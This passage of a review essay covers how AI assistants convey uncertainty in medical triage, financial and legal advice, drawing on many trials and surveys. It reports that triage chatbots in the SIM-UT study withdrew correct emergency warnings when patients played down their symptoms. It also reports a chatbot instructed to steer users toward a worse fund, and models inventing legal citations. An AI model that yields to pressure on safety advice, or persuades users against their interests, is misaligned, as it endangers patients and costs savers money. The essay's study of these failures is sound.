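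Breda and colleagues counted a list as correct if its first five entries included the diagnosis that the participant reported getting from a clinician. The versions that asked standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and the versions that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was 27.6% higher on average with an interview than without one. The ordinary chat was therefore right about 47% of the time if that figure means percentage points, or about 59% if it means a relative gain.

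The trial is good evidence that an assistant should ask about symptoms before it answers. It doesn't show whether users then make better decisions, because it scored the assistant's list and not what people did with it. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and clinicians reviewed 517 of those cases.

People seem willing to answer the questions. In four studies with 163 people, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025, *Towards Better Health Conversations*) found that participants valued questions about their situation even when these delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded comparison, participants rated an assistant that asked such questions as more helpful than one that did not. But in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people read an answer less carefully after a chatbot had questioned them, so an interview may repair the first loss but make users less likely to notice a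 remaining error.

An interview can also take too long in an emergency. *CARE-Bench* recommends responding to a vague description with a few targeted questions and brief safety precautions, instead of a long answer that mixes self-care tips, emergency warnings and more questions. The long answer may contain the right advice, but a lay user may not be able to tell which part to act on now.

### Missed emergencies in newer systems

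In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department in 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies. It also sent patients to a doctor in 83 of 128 answers about problems they could have monitored at home.

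The first figure comes from 64 answers about just two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In 128 further answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke, the system never under-triaged. When doctors considered either urgent or emergency care acceptable, the system chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. This is more worrying, because under-triage can do more harm than over-triage.

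Its warnings were also inconsistent. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 answers when the description gave only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the description also included normal test results. A user who has seen such banners before could take a missing one as reassurance.

The test required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the same cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models under-triaged emergencies 17% of the time with the original instructions, 50% when they answered a patient-style message freely, and 21% when they answered the same message with one letter.

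The free answers were not necessarily more dangerous. All those counted as under-triage recommended same-day care, and 60% of the free answers made the urgency depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. A single letter can't express advice such as "Go now if your inhaler isn't helping, otherwise see a doctor today." Such conditional advice may be the most useful way to show doubt in triage, because the user learns which fact is missing and what to do in either case. But it works only if the user checks correctly, and neither study included human users.

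Users may also talk an assistant out of a correct warning. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model. The chatbots first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, then withdrew the urgent advice when the patient played down the symptoms without adding new facts. In one set of tests for Kenya, the chatbots kept the warning in only 2 of 9 scenarios. After the developers revised the chatbots, those built on ChatGPT and MedGemma kept it in every scenario. Satisfaction ratings are unlikely to reveal this failure, because worried users are glad to hear that nothing is wrong.

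Better models have not removed the problem. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test of three models on questions from patients about breathing problems, found that GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers, but all three models rated some cases as less urgent than they were.

Correct urgent advice helps only if people follow it. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates of 2% to 17%, and none of its studies attributed serious harm to the tools. In one study, 53% of patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may not have needed to go, and others may have ignored good advice.

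### Who gives the advice, and whether it is surprising

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested how much the supposed source of advice matters. In July 2025, 1,502 US adults read conversations in which a patient got advice from a licensed nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. One patient asked about eggs and cholesterol, one about chest discomfort and one about freezing her eggs.

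For the first two questions, participants rated the nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Describing an AI as a health specialist therefore did not make its advice more credible, at least among people who saw only one source. The exception was people sceptical of doctors, who tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18).

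Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as its source. Surprising but accurate advice scored 0.20 points lower than expected advice on the diet question and 0.48 points lower on the chest discomfort question. For chest discomfort, the expected advice was to seek emergency care, and the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

People have good reason to hesitate before accepting advice to stay at home with chest discomfort, since a mistake could be fatal. The experiment did not include urgent warnings about symptoms that seem minor, so it can't show whether people would resist those too. Landrum and colleagues also didn't vary how certain the advice sounded, and they measured opinions about what a fictional patient should do. An assistant probably needs to explain surprising advice, though an explanation can also make wrong advice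 more persuasive.

How much an explanation matters may depend on what the user already knows. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 people a simulated diagnosis of either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar disease. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to trust for migraine, and the difference for temporal arteritis was borderline (*p* = 0.09). The study measured only trust, so it can't show which explanation would help someone recognise a wrong diagnosis.

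### A very large effect before surgery

One trial reports an effect far larger than any other in this field. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026), in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, studied 120 patients awaiting planned surgery at a hospital in Türkiye. For half of them, a nurse spent five to seven minutes explaining that AI may support but not replace professionals, that the care team remains responsible, and that information from AI may be general or uncertain. The others had a similar conversation about routine preparation for surgery. Neither group's care involved an AI system.

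Patients who heard about AI then reported less uncertainty about it than the other group, with an average of 7.3 compared with 11.7 on a scale from 4 to 20. The difference was 2.5 standard deviations, and 0.8 counts as large.

The measure explains most of this. The researchers wrote its four questions for the trial, did not validate them separately, and asked them immediately after the conversation. The questions closely followed the nurses' script, which the other group never heard. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen describe the measure as a sign that patients had taken in the message, not as a clinical effect. It also recorded how uncertain patients felt, so a patient who wrongly concluded that AI was reliable would have scored as well as one who understood its limits.

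The main outcome was anxiety shortly before surgery, on an established scale from 4 to 20. After adjustment for initial anxiety, it was 2.6 points lower in the group that heard about AI. That is still a large effect, but patients and nurses knew who had received which conversation, and patients rated their own anxiety soon afterwards. The researchers calculate that a bias of only 0.56 points would bring the difference below the two points they had set as meaningful. They think the true effect is probably smaller than they measured.

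The trial suggests that professionals can discuss AI's limits without frightening patients. It provides little evidence about an assistant that expresses doubt to someone alone at home, because the nurses could answer questions and truthfully promise that the care team was responsible for every decision. A chatbot can tell a user that it may be wrong, but it can't truthfully make that promise unless a clinician is involved.

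### Disclosure and testing

Explaining an AI system as the law requires doesn't necessarily help patients judge how far to trust its advice. According to Woodcock and colleagues, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an AI system's decisions. A symptom checker could meet such a requirement by listing the symptoms that influenced its result, without disclosing how often results of that kind are wrong or which emergency it might have missed.

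Researchers want health AI to be tested before release. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation like that for medical devices, and note that people use these tools for triage even when a disclaimer rules out diagnosis. Bean and colleagues want developers to test with real users. When they replaced their participants with patients simulated by a language model, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, compared with about 43% and less than 35% for the real participants. The simulations also did not predict which scenarios the real participants would find hard to diagnose.

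## Financial and legal advice

An investor or tenant asking for advice can leave out a crucial fact as easily as a patient can. Questions about money and law also involve uncertainties that no expert can resolve, such as what share prices will be next year or how a judge will view a broken promise.

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that around half of adults in the United States and Britain say they use AI for financial guidance. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform that may have an interest in the result. A loss also doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because sensible investments can also lose money.

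### Tax rules, returns and the client's aims

Suppose someone with $10,000 asks whether to pay off a loan that charges 6% a year or put the money in a share fund for a year. The fund's annual returns are normally distributed, with a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

Paying off the loan saves $600 in interest, but only $450 if the interest is tax-deductible and the saver pays 25% tax. An official tax page can settle whether it is deductible. The fund's future return is uncertain, with a 53% chance of beating 6% and a 13% chance of losing more than $1,000. The right choice also depends on the saver's aims. Someone who needs the money for next year's rent should probably not take that 13% chance, while someone with large reserves might.

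The reply "The fund is better, 53% confident" leaves out all of this. A more useful reply would quote the tax rule, give an 80% range for the fund's value after a year ($8,800 to $12,600) and ask when the saver needs the money.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) tested how people judge financial advice. Its 285 US participants each rated advice on four of eight money decisions, such as whether to buy travel insurance or pay for graduate school. The researchers wrote each recommendation in the style of a neutral AI, a financial planner and an online forum. Participants thought the advice acknowledged risk more when the outcome depended on unpredictable events, and less when an established financial principle could settle the decision. But after accounting for participants' other ratings, the researchers found almost no link between how much the advice seemed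 to acknowledge risk and participants' trust in it or willingness to follow it.

Style mattered more. When participants saw all three versions, 47% ranked the planner's style first, 29% the forum's and 24% the AI's. The planner's style still led when the advice was unlabelled, so a chatbot could probably gain from sounding professional without having a professional's knowledge. All three versions made the same recommendation, which the researchers had checked, so the experiment can't show whether a warning about risk would protect anyone from bad advice.

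### Advice with a stated level of certainty

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, compared advice with and without a stated certainty in a game that paid real money. Participants ran an imaginary lemonade stand for 14 days, deciding each day how many cups to make after seeing a weather forecast and the price of lemons. From the third day, they could replace their own number with an adviser's. One group read that an algorithm made its recommendation "with 90 percent certainty". Other groups read about the data behind the recommendation, saw the recommendation alone, or believed that it came from a human expert. The advice was perfect until day 7, when it recommended making ten cups and none sold.

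At first, the stated certainty led more people to take the advice. The wording mattered less while the advice was perfect. After the failure, fewer people abandoned the adviser if they had seen the 90% figure or a detailed description of its data.

People told that advice is 90% certain should expect about one recommendation in ten to fail, so it was sensible for them to keep following it. But the description of the data had a similar effect, even though it did not indicate how often the advice would fail. The figure and the description may both simply have reassured people. The figure was also the same every day, so it could not have warned anyone about day 7.

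In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people in Britain read short summaries of company reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. They then saw an AI's prediction, labelled at random as coming from a system with 51% or 80% accuracy, and answered again.

When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 27% of the time if told it was 51% accurate and 36% if told it was 80% accurate. If they had believed the label, the difference should have been far larger, because someone who can only guess whether a share will rise does better to accept every prediction from a system that is right 80% of the time. The label had a clear effect only on people who were confident in their own first answer, who switched 16% of the time at 51% accuracy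 and 30% at 80%. Those with low confidence switched 40% and 45% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance, and accepted wrong predictions about as often as right ones. Every participant saw a percentage, so the experiment can't show whether either label was better than none.

People may respond more to who gives the advice than to how reliable it is. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports that the stated quality checks behind an automated investment adviser had almost no effect on most outcomes, including trust. People invested more with an adviser described as mathematically verified, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whether the adviser was human significantly affected how much they invested.

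*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a German savings bank in which some customers received investment advice from an AI alone and others received advice on which a human banker had the final say. The sample was 137 customers, according to HEC Paris. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, and the banker's involvement did not make the advice worse. A bank could therefore increase reliance by adding a person's name to the advice, even if that person does not improve it.

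A projected result can also be persuasive. In a pilot study in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed wrong AI recommendations 62% of the time with no explanation and 71% of the time when they saw a predicted outcome. An assistant that gives a single expected return with its recommendation may have the same effect, which is another reason to show a range.

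### One portfolio out of many

Users normally see only one of the many answers a model might give to the same question. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked two OpenAI models from 2024 to divide a pension among 11 products, 100 times each. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common answer 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times. These counts exaggerate how much each model's answers varied, because two portfolios that differ by a few percentage points count as different answers. But GPT-4 Turbo's most common portfolio had 60% of the money in products with the two highest risk grades, compared with 20% in GPT-4o's.

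The researchers then had 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions choose a portfolio, see one of these two recommendations at random, and choose again. A bonus depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of the difference between the recommendations (95% interval 30% to 43%). Of all participants, 81% changed their portfolio, almost all of them towards the advice.

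The riskier recommendation raised expected returns by roughly one percentage point a year and volatility by about two, compared with the cautious one. It made no detectable difference to the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. Adding a short explanation did not detectably change how far people followed the advice. Although 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, this was true for only 3%.

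The model a saver was given therefore affected how much risk they took. Everyone in a group saw the same portfolio, although the two portfolios suited people with different attitudes to risk. Neither was wrong, so adding "85% confident" to either would have meant little. An assistant could show both and ask which the saver would prefer after a bad year. Choi and colleagues did not test this, but it would at least make clear that the choice is the saver's.

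### When the adviser misunderstands the client

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an assistant gets the client's aims wrong. Sixty participants played investors described in short stories, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, asked about their preferences and then discussed four shares with them. Participants ranked the shares, and the researchers scored each ranking against an expert's, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

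| Adviser | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Knew nothing about the client | 0.11 |
| Used what the client had told it | 0.31 |
| Same adviser, when it had understood most of the client's preferences | 0.48 |
| Same adviser, when it had not | −0.23 |

An adviser that had misunderstood its client apparently steered people towards unsuitable shares. Participants' ratings barely reflected this. They rated the personalised adviser significantly higher only for the information it provided, not for trust or how well it understood their needs.

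The model captured 70% of participants' preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. Some of the misunderstandings arose because participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" shares. Before recommending anything, an assistant could restate the user's preferences in plain words, such as "You want steady income and would sell if the price fell by a fifth."

The researchers also compared a cheerful adviser with a careful one that used more uncertain and negative language. Rankings were better with the careful adviser (0.26 compared with 0.12), but participants were more willing to use the cheerful one (5.5 compared with 4.9 out of seven). Satisfaction and good advice may conflict here, but only 31 people took part, and the paper reports no test of the difference in rankings. The cheerful adviser also tended to overlook serious drawbacks of the shares, so the careful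 one may have helped by giving more complete information rather than by sounding unsure.

The client's description also matters with much stronger models. Choukhmane and colleagues had 952 US adults write requests for financial advice, gave them to GPT-5.2 (2025), and simulated the results of following its advice for life. The advice was mostly sensible, with larger emergency savings and more diversified funds than people actually had. But average simulated wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher for requests from men than for requests from women, mainly because the model recommended a larger share of stocks to men.

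About two thirds of the gap between men and women in recommended stock funds came from differences in what they wrote. The other third appeared when researchers added a phrase such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests. The model apparently used the client's sex as a clue to something it could have asked about, such as how long the money could stay invested. A more structured request, with full details of the client's finances, improved some of the advice.

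### Fees, sales and financial rules

Doubt about the future can also distract from a question that has a certain answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For regular payments of a fixed size, the final value is

(payment − purchase fee) × (1 − closing fee) × growth,

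where growth stands for the combined effect of market returns on all the payments. Because growth is the same for both funds, the better fund is better whatever the market does.

Suppose fund A charges $1 per payment and 4% of the final balance, while fund B charges $4 and 1%. Ignoring growth, someone who pays in $50 a month keeps 49 × 0.96 = $47.04 of each payment with A and 46 × 0.99 = $45.54 with B. At $200 a month, the amounts are $191.04 and $194.04. A is better below $100 a month and B is better above it. A warning that nobody can predict the market would be true, but it wouldn't affect this choice.

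Some participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini and instructed to promote one of the funds. The chatbot raised the share of participants who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not weaken its influence. Human advisers who earned a commission were less persuasive than the chatbot, whichever fund they promoted. Herweg concludes in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026) that "simply being transparent about the use of AI is therefore not enough".

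A confidence label from a chatbot like this would be part of the sales pitch. A calculator that shows both final values for the user's own monthly payment would protect the user better, because it would show how much a bad recommendation could cost.

Financial rules already require firms to address some of these doubts. Under the European Union's MiFID II rules, a firm giving investment advice must ask about the client's knowledge, finances and objectives, and may not recommend anything if it can't get the information it needs. It must also warn that forecasts are not a reliable guide to future performance. In the United States, Rule 2214 of FINRA, which oversees brokers, covers interactive tools that estimate the chances of investment outcomes. Firms must explain a tool's limitations and main assumptions, and disclose that its results may vary with each use.

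The duty to ask seems more valuable than the warnings, judging by how badly people did with an adviser that had misunderstood them. But these rules apply to regulated firms, and the maker of a general chatbot may not be one.

### What the law says, how courts apply it, and where

A tenant who asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit faces a similar mixture of doubts. State law sets the deadline for returning the deposit, which is 21 days in California and 14 for most tenancies in New York, so the assistant needs to know the state and the move-out date. Whether a scratched floor counts as ordinary wear is a judgment, and two judges with the same facts might disagree.

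Lay users seem willing to act on a model's legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), participants read advice on traffic, planning and property law from ChatGPT or from British lawyers and rated their willingness to act on it from one to nine. They were more willing to act on the model's advice, although lay people could distinguish it from the lawyers'. The experiment varied who wrote the advice and whether participants knew this, but not how the advice expressed doubt. The ratings also don't show whether the advice was right.

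*LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) examined more than 3,800 questions that people put to a legal assistant. Only about 3% clearly treated it as a search engine, and another 3% as a human expert. Many of the rest still seemed to seek advice or an opinion. Lawyers would prefer a narrower role for such tools, and the paper cites principles by Cheong and colleagues meant to keep language models from giving legal opinions.

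The line between legal information and legal advice matters because many places allow only lawyers to give legal advice. *In With the Old* (2026), a paper on software that helps people prepare legal documents, warns that adding a chatbot to help users write factual statements may draw accusations of unauthorised practice, or even of coaching a witness. A company could respond by having the chatbot quote the rule and name the facts on which it depends. This would help users more than attaching a disclaimer to everything, and it is closer to information than to an opinion.

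### Invented cases and discredited arguments

People without lawyers are taking AI-written documents to court. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in two California counties in 2026. Using AI is not an error in itself, and it may have helped some of these people bring a good case.

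Some documents cite cases that don't exist. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a barrister's count of suspected and confirmed British examples reached 100 in October 2026. The count can't show how common the problem is, because it leaves out unnoticed false citations and all accurate documents. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), a trade publication article, lawyers in the United States describe lawsuits against mortgage companies that contain both fabricated citations and debunked legal arguments.

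These two errors need different remedies. Comparing repeated answers has a good chance of exposing an invented case, because the model may well invent a different one next time. It probably won't expose a discredited argument that circulates widely online, because the model may repeat it every time.

Courts require whoever presents a document to check it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers and people who represent themselves certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments have a proper basis. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources.

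A percentage does little to relieve a litigant of the duty to check citations. If a document cites ten cases and each is 97% likely to be real, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, so the litigant still has to look up all ten. A program can look them up before it shows the answer and leave out any it can't find. Checking automatically whether a real case supports the argument is much harder, so the assistant should also show the relevant passage.

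### Which findings carry over

None of these financial and legal experiments compared a hedge, a percentage and a range on the same advice, so designers have to rely on results from other tasks, some of which apply better than others.

Questions about tax rules and statutes, like those about drug doses, have correct answers that the lay user doesn't know, so the findings on medical hedges and on links probably apply. Hedges would make people warier of right and wrong answers alike, and few people would open a link, so the assistant should quote the relevant sentence of the statute next to its claim. The effects may differ in size by subject, as reliance did in the quiz by Zhou and colleagues.

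Investment returns resemble the bus arrivals and house prices in earlier experiments, so ranges or dot plots should suit them if the forecast is sound. Numerical forecasts suit court decisions less well. A statement such as "Of 100 tenants like you, 60 win" requires records of many similar cases, and a case is often decided by the details that make it different from the others. Without such records, an assistant would do better to list the facts that usually help or hurt a tenant.

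When the assistant is unsure because the user hasn't mentioned something, the health interviews are the best guide, and they suggest that the assistant should ask for the missing information before it answers.

### A filing deadline

Suppose someone in California tells an assistant, "I've just been sued. How long do I have to respond?" A process server handed over the papers on Monday 2 March 2026. The answer depends on the court and the type of case:

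| Court and type of case | Time to respond | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| California court, eviction | 10 court days | 16 March |
| Federal court | 21 days | 23 March |
| California court, most other civil cases | 30 days | 1 April |

Suppose 100 people ask how long they have to respond to a lawsuit. Of these, 20 face eviction, 10 are in federal court and 70 have another civil case in a California court. Telling them all "You have 30 days, 70% confident" would be perfectly calibrated, but 30 people would get a date that is too late. If they relied on it, the other side could ask the court for a judgment against them without a hearing on their defence. A better model couldn't raise the 70%, because the question doesn't include the court or the type of case.

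The user can find the type of case on the court papers. The assistant could reply, "The deadline depends on the court and the type of case. If the top of the first page says 'Unlawful Detainer', this is an eviction and you have 10 court days. Until you have checked, it's safest to treat 16 March as your deadline." The check takes a minute, and responding early is far less risky than responding late.

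Some doubt remains after the user replies. Until the end of 2024, California gave tenants only five court days to respond to an eviction case, so a model trained on older pages may still give that figure, perhaps every time. A tenant who relied on it would respond early, not late. Quoting the current statute with its date would reveal the error, while a confidence score might not.

A judge can sometimes cancel the judgment if the tenant missed the deadline because of an excusable mistake. The decision depends on the reason for the delay and how quickly the tenant acts. The assistant has no sound basis for giving the chance as a percentage, but it can tell the tenant to call a legal aid office the same day and to have the papers and the date they were delivered ready.
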